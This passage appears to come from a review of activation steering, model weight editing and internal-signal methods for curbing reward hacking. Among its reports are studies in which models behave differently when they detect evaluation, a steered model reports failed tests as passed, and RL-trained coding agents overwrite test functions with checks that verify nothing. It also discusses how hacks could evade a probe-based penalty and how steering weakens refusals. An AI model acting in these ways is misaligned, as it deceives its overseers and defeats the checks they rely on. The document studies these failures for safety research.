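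Mediocre answers can also get high scores. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies minimum ratings for fluency and instruction-following to AxBench results from three models. With a minimum of 1.0, no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses rose sharply, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost most. At 1.7, none of the 50 concepts met the minimum for every method.

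Efficiency isn't a strong reason to prefer steering either. Stanford NLP calculates that, for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, a 400-token steering prompt adds 0.24% to the computation in a 4,096-token context and 0.06% in a 16,384-token one. Adding a vector takes even less computation, but developers have to build it and integrate it into the software that runs the model.

A better reason to use steering is that users may find it harder to undo. Wu and colleagues also trained their edits to suppress concepts, and these edits held up against adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction. Meek and colleagues left open whether a user could talk a steered model back into reward hacking. Wu's result is encouraging on that question, but a topic is easier to define than every way to cheat.

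### Steering longer text

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a steered model writes well. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 contrasting pairs of texts and used it to change a summary's topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity.

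Steering worked well for controlling everything except toxicity. On news articles, the smallest Llama model's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering and had almost no effect on the quality of the text.

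At strengths above 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, so a summary steered towards positive sentiment might include good news that was not in the article. At even higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more worrying because the summary still reads well. The oversteered Qwen similarly gave false good news when it reported failed tests as passed.

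Toxicity was different because the models' safety training counteracted it. Steering had little effect until it was strong enough to ruin the text, and the models then often repeated toxic words in loops. A vector that accurately represents a behaviour can still fail to produce it coherently when earlier training works against that behaviour.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. This gives developers a practical reason to use steering as a supplement to prompting, since the vector can then be weak enough to cause little damage.

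### After the model changes

A steering vector depends on the activations of the model it came from. More training could change how the model represents a concept, which would make the old vector useless. Developers update their models often, so having to rebuild and retest an edit after every update would be a lot of work.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, found that a vector can survive further training. They wanted to counteract evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. They created an example in two steps:

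1. They trained a model on documents that described it as writing Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in normal use. Other documents taught it that a certain cue always meant it was being tested.
2. They used expert iteration, which trains a model on selected examples of its own output, to make it write type hints in evaluations.

The trained model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering made it behave in tests as it would in normal use, even though the researchers had taken the steering vector from the original model, before either training step.

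The vector can't have been fitted to the new habit, because the habit didn't exist when the vector was made. The most natural explanation is that the original model already represented the difference between tests and normal use, and the new training connected a behaviour to that representation. This fits Herd's view that later training often selects from concepts a model has already learned. It also suggests that developers could prepare for unwanted behaviour by saving vectors for important concepts before a risky stage of training.

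But the habit was harmless and the researchers had taught it deliberately. Long reinforcement learning runs may change a model much more. Even in a specially trained model, a vector isn't necessarily the best tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests a model whose use of a particular marker depends on whether it seems to be under evaluation. Telling this model that a scenario was not an evaluation cut its use of the marker almost to zero on every dataset, and vectors were less effective. Telling it instead that it was deployed worked much less well.

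Vectors can also keep part of their effect when researchers move them between related models. Sinii and colleagues swapped their trained mathematics vectors between base models and fine-tuned versions from the same family. The transferred vectors usually helped, giving, for example, 28%, 38% and 74% of the gain that a model got from its own vectors. Related models therefore share some structure, but a safety measure that lost between a quarter and three quarters of its effect after an update would need replacing.

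### The best steering strength

A stronger vector usually changes the target behaviour more and does more damage elsewhere. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a mathematical account of this trade-off. Let $r$ be the steering strength. They measure behaviour, $B$, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness, $P$, as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. In simplified form, their two theorems give a minimum for behaviour and a maximum for helpfulness:

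$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(kr + \mathrm{artanh}\,B_0\big), \qquad P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)(1 + qr^2)}$$

$B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering, $k$ reflects how well the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers, and $q$ reflects how much it disturbs unrelated answers. The table uses $B_0 = -0.5$, $P_0 = 0.8$, $k = 1$ and $q = 0.08$.

| Strength | Behaviour is at least | Helpfulness is at most |
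|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 40% |

Behaviour improves roughly in proportion to $r$ until it nears its limit, while helpfulness at first falls in proportion to $r^2$. Most of the improvement therefore comes while the loss of helpfulness is still small.

The square comes from treating the side effects as random noise. On an unrelated question, steering raises the logits of some wrong answers and lowers others. A model turns logits into probabilities with an exponential function, so raising a logit adds slightly more weight than lowering it by the same amount removes. If one wrong answer's logit rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1, their average weight grows by a factor of $(e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1})/2 \approx 1.005$. With changes of 0.2, the factor is about 1.020, so doubling the noise makes the wrong answers gain about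 four times as much weight.

For moderate strengths, we can summarise the trade-off as a gain of $ar$ and a cost of $br^2$. The net benefit is

$$N(r) = ar - br^2$$

It is greatest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dN}{dr} = a - 2br = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad N(r^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 2$, the best strength is 2.5.

| Strength | Gain | Cost | Net benefit |
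|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 | −12 |

At the best strength, the cost is always half the gain. At twice that strength, the cost cancels the gain completely.

This calculation needs the gain and the loss in the same units, so someone has to decide how many correct answers a given improvement in behaviour is worth. If they decide that lost answers matter twice as much, $b$ doubles to 4 and the best strength halves to 1.25. The calculation also assumes that the gain is still linear and the loss still quadratic at the chosen strength. However, the gain levels off as behaviour approaches its limit, and the loss is quadratic only near zero strength.

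The theorems rest on three assumptions. The change in the model's final layer has to grow in proportion to the steering strength. That change has to separate aligned answers from misaligned ones, although Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows some errors. Its effect on the most likely answers to unrelated questions has to be random.

They tested the theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B, using vectors for harmful and racist behaviour. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's behaviour, with a fairly small loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. Programming ability also peaked close to zero steering and fell as steering increased in either direction. Tan and colleagues' results are a problem for the second assumption, however, because when steering shifts behaviour the wrong way on an input, the gain is negative and more strength won't help.

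The theory also implies that strong enough steering can guarantee an aligned answer to any prompt, which Wolf and colleagues see as an advantage over prompting. But in practice, a model could need so much steering to reach this guarantee that it would no longer be useful.

### When the damage isn't random

Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and steering for something unrelated can weaken those refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for various traits, none explicitly about refusal, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and others less likely. The changes were usually modest for plain requests but sometimes reached tens of percentage points for those designed to get around the models' safeguards.

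The researchers traced this to how much the vectors overlapped with a direction in each model associated with refusal. Vectors that pointed partly against this direction weakened refusals, while those that pointed partly along it strengthened them. In five of the six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on safety. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. Within the Qwen family, larger models were more sensitive to the overlap.

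A trait's name is therefore a poor guide to the risks of steering towards it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to be more compliant or to answer in a fixed format, both ordinary product features, weakened their refusals even though the vectors were built from harmless data. It recommends testing steered models against attacks before release, as developers would with a new model.

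These effects break the assumption that side effects are random. Noise mostly cancels out at low strengths, but a vector that points against refusal pushes the same way every time, so the damage can begin in proportion to $r$. If we add a cost of $dr$ to the earlier calculation, the best strength becomes

$$r^* = \frac{a - d}{2b}$$

With $a = 10$, $b = 2$ and $d = 4$, the best steering strength falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the greatest net benefit falls from 12.5 to 4.5. If $d$ is larger than $a$, even a little steering does more harm than good. This never happens with random noise, because the first small step does almost no harm.

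A developer can reduce the overlap by projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector. Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the vectors' effects on safety but did not eliminate them. The reduction is good evidence that the overlap was partly responsible. However, the method works only for a direction that the developer already knows to protect, and nobody may have thought to look for one behind, for example, an agent's ability to notice a failed test.

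### Steering only where it is needed

Adding a vector to every token also causes side effects on tokens that needed no change. Suppose only 10 of the 100 tokens in an answer affect the target behaviour, with the gain spread evenly across those 10 and the side effects spread evenly across all 100. A perfect selector would steer only those 10 and keep the whole gain with a tenth of the side effects. A selector that finds 8 of them and wrongly picks 12 others would keep 80% of the gain with 20% of the side effects.

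Capping and the selective honesty methods of Herbster and colleagues use the model's activation to determine when to steer. Braun and colleagues tried a related rule for summaries. They checked the activation before each token and steered only if it was no further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but generally weakened control.

With all these rules, the direction that changes a behaviour also has to detect when to intervene, and Wilhelm and Kao's agents showed that it can be bad at this. Heyman and Vandeputte separate the two jobs. Their method changes the activation $h_i$ of token $i$ to

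$$h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^{\top}h_i + b_0)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b_0$ form a separate detector that sets how much to steer each token. They vary the amount by token because they had found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others. Neither constant steering nor methods that push every token to the same projection reproduce this pattern. Their method's advantage over other kinds of steering was clearest when they required highly coherent answers.

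Another option is to steer only while the model reads the prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer a few prompt tokens and then let the model write its answer unsteered. The edit still affects the answer because the model attends to its stored representation of the prompt as it writes. On AxBench, this worked better than steering every token when they trained both kinds of vector with their method. It also gave a better balance between preserving general ability and resisting attempts to undo the steering.

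Their method trains the steering strength along with the direction, so developers don't have to choose a strength for each vector by comparing outputs. The effect could persist over contexts of about 1,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B. A coding agent like the one in Meek and colleagues' experiment can produce far more text than that, so prompt-only steering would need testing over much longer contexts before anyone relied on it to prevent reward hacking.

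## Side effects of editing weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit stays in place, and so do its side effects. Most of what researchers know about these side effects comes from editing facts a model has learned, such as which city a landmark is in, because it is fairly easy to check whether the model's answer has changed.

### Giving one key a new value

Much of this work builds on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each transformer layer contains a small two-stage network, and ROME treats the matrix $W$ in that network's second stage as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is an input vector to $W$, such as the one produced when the model has just processed "Space Needle". The value $Wk$ is the output vector, which might encode that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

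To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor needs its key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$. Meng and colleagues found the key by averaging over short texts that ended with the subject's name. To find the value, they adjusted a vector until the model answered "Paris", with a penalty to stop the model's general idea of the subject from drifting. The update is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

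where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in the layer. When we multiply $\hat W$ by $k_*$, the denominator cancels:

$$\hat W k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$$

The edited key therefore gets exactly its new value. Any other key shifts by

$$\hat W k - Wk = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The share $s(k)$ measures how much a key overlaps with the edited one. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the update disturb the stored keys as little as possible overall.

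Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and $W$ is the identity matrix, so each key's value is the key itself. An editor wants (1, 0) to return (1, 4). $C$ has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, which gives $s(k) = k_1 - k_2/2$.

| Key | Share $s(k)$ | Value before | Value after | Value after, if the update ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
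| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 5) |

An update that ignored $C$ would shift the output for one of the other keys by 4. ROME shifts the outputs for both by 2, which halves the total squared error. If the layer held only (1, 0) and (1, 1), the update could have left the output for (1, 1) unchanged, but with three keys in two dimensions, it has to change the output for at least one other key. A real layer has thousands of dimensions but may well hold many more associations than dimensions.

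Like steering, the edit adds one fixed vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, but how much it adds depends on the input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) similarly describes edits to columns of this matrix as a steering vector that a neuron's activation switches on.

ROME's edits looked very precise in the first results. After edits that gave GPT-2 XL false facts, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, it assigned the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same facts reduced the 78.1% to 40.4%.

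### Implications that fail to update

Changing one fact usually means others should change too. If Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, he is also Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models' answers reflected such implications. They also tested whether a model could combine the new fact with others it had learned, whether the edit applied to the subject's other names, and whether facts that should stay the same did. They counted only successful edits, and only related questions that the model could answer beforehand.

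Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Models nearly always applied an edit to a subject's other names, but after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got only 26.5% of the logical consequences right. Telling a model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better, scoring an average of 29 points higher than ROME in LLaMA.

Many of the failures were new errors rather than old knowledge staying in place. In a sample of 200 errors after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. In the rest, it said the answer was unknown or gave a wrong or unrelated one.

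Newer studies have found much the same problem. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that related facts still mostly fail to update after an edit, though it tests only GPT-2 models. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edits usually changed the targeted fact but carried over much less well to questions requiring several steps of reasoning. The gap was larger in smaller models.

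Models that reason before answering are harder to edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could produce the correct next token, but the model's reasoning often then returned to the old fact. *CRANE* (2026) reports that in reasoning models that also process images, editing methods generalised only when they changed the weights deeply, and those changes also destroyed the format of the models' reasoning.

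This suggests that edits to a reasoning model's goals may not last. The model would still have everything else it had learned alongside the old goal, and might reason its way back to that goal.

### Ability lost over many edits

Small shifts to other keys can add up. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated key by 2% of the size of a typical edit. After 1,000 edits, the total shift would be about $0.02 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$ times the size of a typical edit if the shifts were in random directions, and 20 times the size of a typical edit if they all pointed the same way.

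Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured the damage on eight tasks, including reasoning, dialogue and summarisation. Performance generally fell as they made more edits with ROME. With one older method, a single edit reduced LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task. They attributed the damage to overfitting, because the edits changed the weights more than the new facts required. To limit it, they kept only the largest relative changes in each update and set the rest to zero. This preserved over 94% of the editing performance and much more of the models' general ability than unrestricted editing did.

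Editing methods have since become much more stable. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that earlier methods reduced models' performance on language tasks almost to zero within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse over 20,877 edits. The method in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also kept performance close to the original model's throughout a long sequence of edits.

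But editing can also cause damage that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how a model chooses between its own knowledge and a retrieved document that disagrees with it. In the clearest case, 1,000 edits left the model's MMLU score unchanged, but it made about twenty times as many errors in deciding what to trust as it did after random weight changes of a matched size. The damage affected facts that nobody had edited. Like the oversteered Qwen, this model had lost a form of judgement.

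### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran the model normally, then added noise to the subject's name so that the model usually got the answer wrong. They then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. States in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. ROME also worked best there on average, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored its facts.

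*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. The choice of layer affected how well edits worked, but the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Some later studies skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026), for example, used the default layer in a standard editing library.

Hase's result is a problem for Wentworth's plan to retarget a search, because knowing where a model stores a concept might not show which weights to change. It also means that an edit can work without that knowledge, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor has found the mechanism behind a behaviour.

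### Realistic answers and later fine-tuning

Many strong results for editing came from unusually easy tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let them answer normally. The average success rate in Llama 2 7B Chat was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

The older tests often used the same prompt for editing and testing. They also fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. They gave credit for partly correct answers. They ignored any text beyond the length of the correct answer, which hid a common failure where the model answers correctly and then adds an error. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". With ROME in Llama 3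 8B, success fell from 95% to 48% when the researchers let the model decide where to stop.

The table shows success rates for Llama 3 8B. MEMIT extends ROME to editing many facts at once, and FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in sequence, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
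| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |

ROME was the best of the three for a single edit but almost useless after a thousand. The newer, more stable editors should do better over long sequences of edits, but an editor can preserve a model's general ability without getting it to answer realistic questions correctly.

Edits can also fade when developers train the model further, even on unrelated data. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning on common-sense questions weakened edits in most cases. The largest drop was for AlphaEdit, which protects existing knowledge by confining its changes to directions that this knowledge barely uses. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can also make changes freely in those directions, so confining edits to them protects other facts but does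 little to protect the edits.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts were less durable than facts learned in original training. It suggests this is because original training presents a fact in many wordings and spreads it over several layers, while an edit often relies on one wording and a few layers. Freezing the edited layer during later fine-tuning helped preserve the edit.

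### What carries over from facts to goals

Interference and fading should also affect edits to goals, because they come from how the weights work, not from what is being edited. The problem of implications is probably worse for goals. Cohen and colleagues could write rules for how changing who someone's mother is affects who their siblings are, but they found it unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

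Researchers have not agreed on which behaviours should change when a model's goal is edited. Suppose a developer edits a model to be open about its failures. The model should tell users when tests fail. It is less clear whether the model should also give harsher feedback on a beginner's poem, refuse to help plan a surprise party, or stop bluffing in poker. Without an answer, researchers can't say which changes are successful generalisation and which are side effects.

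A goal also has no natural key. An edit about the Space Needle can take effect only when its name appears, but honesty should matter whether the input is about tax returns or software. For ROME to affect such different inputs, $s(k)$ would have to be large for nearly all of them. The edit would then add almost the same vector everywhere, much like ordinary steering, and lose the selectivity that is its main advantage. Weight arithmetic for sycophancy and the transplants between toy game agents changed weights more broadly, but both derived those changes from fine-tuned copies.

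### Editing moral judgements and conduct

In 2024, Ripa and Davies tested this directly on GPT-2 XL, a very old model, by editing moral judgements as if they were facts. An edit might change "cheating on an exam" from an example of dishonesty to one of creativity. They chose unusual judgements to make the test difficult. The table shows average scores on 1,200 edits, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Action reworded | Linking verb reworded |
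|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (weight edit) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new judgement perfectly for the original wording but usually failed to give it when the action was described differently, such as "committing academic dishonesty". This fits the formula, because ROME built its key from the original wording, and a paraphrase can produce a key that overlaps little with it. The researchers suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely across a model's weights than facts are. LoRA generalised much better, but it is a compact form of ordinary training. None of these tests shows whether the model itself would cheat.

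Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, came closer to editing conduct. They asked models what they would do in moral scenarios, such as whether to share credit for a group project or exaggerate their part. They compared ROME, a true weight edit, with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, and with prompt instructions, which change no weights. ROME and FT-M were generally more effective than instructions, and could make a model's choices better or worse.

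A single edit could also shift a model's moral accuracy across many other scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that editing can change a model's overall moral alignment. However, their definition of a successful edit requires the model's behaviour to stay unchanged on every input outside the edit's target. By that standard, the broad shift is a side effect, even when it improves the model's answers. A developer who wanted to correct one kind of behaviour couldn't be sure that the model's other values would stay the same.

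They also report that Llama 3 8B kept its general abilities after editing, but one score looks suspiciously high. The unedited model got 99.6% on GSM8K, while Sinii and colleagues measured 66.0% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If the grading was too lenient, the test could have missed a real loss of ability.

Other attempts have been more limited. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes editing a model to evaluate things as a human expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. *PersonaEdit* (2026) edits weights to reflect individual users' preferences. Editing many preferences at once remains difficult, so its method groups them and edits only a representative selection.

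### Changing measured utilities

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to the idea of editing a value function. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. The utilities fit the choices better in larger models, and probes could predict them from a model's activations. The researchers proposed "utility control", which rewrites these values to match a chosen target, in their case a simulated citizens' assembly with profiles based on US census data.

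They describe this as reshaping the preferences that underlie a model's behaviour, rather than training on a noisy measure of human approval. But they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the target's preferences, rather than editing the weights directly. This avoids rewarding outcomes, though any errors in the simulated citizens' preferences would carry over to the model.

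Training changed which outcomes the model said it preferred, and the model reached 90.6% accuracy on test preferences. But when it answered open-ended questions, the share of answers that matched its own highest-rated outcome fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

### A priority with known weights

The clearest example of actually editing a priority comes from much smaller models. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained models to choose between keeping a promise to run a workshop and running a different one that would help more people. In one experiment, each model answered questions about which workshop to choose, which would keep the promise, and which would help more people. Ji replaced the weights that signalled the question about which workshop to choose with a copy of those for the question about which would help more people.

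All 12 models switched from always keeping the promise to always helping the larger group, and they still answered the factual questions perfectly. But the models were answering a different question, so the edit was not the precise change of values it resembles. Ji then scored the same answers against a more moderate policy, which breaks a promise only when doing so helps at least three more people. The edited models passed every case where the difference in group size was large and failed every case where it was small.

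In another experiment, Ji used a model that scored each workshop as

$$\text{score} = n + w$$

where $n$ is the number of people it would help and $w$ is the weight of any commitment to run it. Training had set $w$ to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji changed these to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scored 5.5, enough to beat an unpromised one for five but not one for six.

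After the edit, the models making ordinary promises helped the larger group in every case where they should have, and they kept their promises as often as before when the gap between the groups was small. With formal pledges, they helped the larger group in 83.3% of the cases where they should have, and the remaining errors came from misreading a number in the description.

Even this edit had an unplanned consequence. Ji had chosen how a formal pledge and an ordinary promise should each compare with no commitment, but the new weights also changed how they compared with each other. A formal pledge now outweighed an ordinary promise by the equivalent of helping only two more people, instead of about 12. When the workshop with the ordinary promise would help exactly two more people, the scores tied and the model chose whichever option came first, so reversing the order of the options produced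 36 new inconsistencies.

Ji could calculate the cause because the model had only two commitment weights and Ji knew what each one did. A language model's priorities aren't labelled in this way. Ji also tried to prepare a test in which an independent editor would have to find the right change in a less structured model, but the unedited models did not learn the two policies reliably enough for editing to begin.

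## What happens when internal edits are combined with training

Developers usually apply steering and weight editing to a finished model. If they still want reinforcement learning's gains in ability, they have to deal with reward hacking as the model learns it, and several newer methods use the model's internals to do so. These methods still rely on a training signal, so the faults of outcome-based feedback could return in a new form. For example, a model might lower an internal measure of hacking (its activation along a direction, or a probe's output) without hacking any less.

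The methods follow four designs.

| Design | What training optimises | Could the reading improve without better conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| An internal reading used as a penalty | The task reward minus a penalty for a high reading | Yes, and a lower reading earns reward directly |
| Steering while training runs | The usual reward or examples, with activations shifted | Yes, if the model learns the behaviour by a route the steering doesn't touch, though nothing rewards a low reading |
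| Limits on which representations may change | The usual reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model | Yes, if the model can hack without changing what the limit protects |
| Edits to the reward model | The edited reward model's score | Yes, because the trained model can look for other outputs that the reward model overrates |

### Hacking that fails, stops and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested a penalty based on an internal reading. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing this permission would normally be simpler than any internal method, but they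 kept it because overwriting the function is easy to distinguish from honest work.

Hacking went through three phases. For about the first 10 training steps, many outputs replaced the tests with new ones, but the model's own code still failed them, so the hacks earned little reward. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing, and hacking dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared in five repeated runs of each model.

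Hacking seems to return when honest attempts rarely succeed. On easier problems, Phi kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama found fewer and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 outputs, could count towards each update, and hacking returned sooner as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. This fits GRPO, which gives a successful hack its largest advantage when every honest attempt in its group fails. Because hacking can return later, a low hack rate early in training is weak evidence of safety. A developer who checked these models at step 20 would have seen mostly honest attempts.

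### Subtracting a reading from the reward

Wu and Tang used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction for taking shortcuts. One pair contrasts a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, with one who fixes the underlying problem. A randomly chosen hack scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen non-hack about 97% of the time. For verbosity, formality and code style directions, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less consistently than the shortcut direction did.

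Their method, Advantage Modification, changes each output's reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. If $s_i$ is the shortcut reading for output $i$, the method first compares it with the other readings in the group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\max(\mathrm{std}(s),\, 0.1)}$$

It then reduces the reward $r_i$ in one of two ways, written here for a whole output:

$$\text{additive: } r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i, 0), \qquad \text{multiplicative: } r_i' = r_i\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\big)$$

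Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and $\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$ is 1 when the reading is above the group's average and 0 otherwise. (The paper describes taking the reading at the last token of the prompt. But all outputs in a group share a prompt, so that reading would be identical for all of them and the penalty would always be zero. The method can work only if the reading also depends on the output.)

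The penalty is one-sided, so the model gets no bonus for an unusually low reading. If it did, it could increase its reward just by pushing the reading down, which Wu and Tang describe as a second-order form of hacking.

The table uses invented readings for a group of four outputs, with $\alpha = 2$ as in the main experiments.

| Output | Shortcut reading | Original reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage, additive | Advantage, multiplicative |
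|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 3.5 | +1.00 | +1.72 | +1.42 |
| Hack | 5 | 3.5 | +1.00 | −0.80 | −1.41 |
| Failed attempt | 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Failed attempt | 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With either form of the penalty, the update reinforces only the honest solution.

In the multiplicative version, setting $\alpha = 2$ makes the multiplier negative for every reading above the average, so the hack's reward in this example falls from 3.5 to about −2.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the hack's reward would be 0.53, slightly more than that of a failed honest attempt. This probably explains why Phi's hack rate fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, then levelled off.

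A one-sided penalty doesn't fully remove the incentive to lower the reading. If every output in a group is a hack, those with below-average readings keep their full reward while the others lose theirs. The update then favours the hacks that the direction detects least well.

Wu and Tang compared their method with two others. One removed the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it generated its training outputs. The other used a language model as a judge and penalised outputs that it flagged as exploiting the evaluator. The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could still overwrite the tests, and how many problems they solved when they could not.

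| Method during training | Phi, hacked | Phi, solved | Llama, hacked | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
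| None, but tests protected in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty worked best and recovered most of the lost ability, but models trained with it still hacked far more than those trained with protected tests. The multiplicative penalty beat the judge by only 7 to 9 percentage points. The additive penalty used the same internal reading but did much worse than the judge, so the form of the penalty mattered at least as much as the signal's source. The multiplicative penalty also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in one Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in another.

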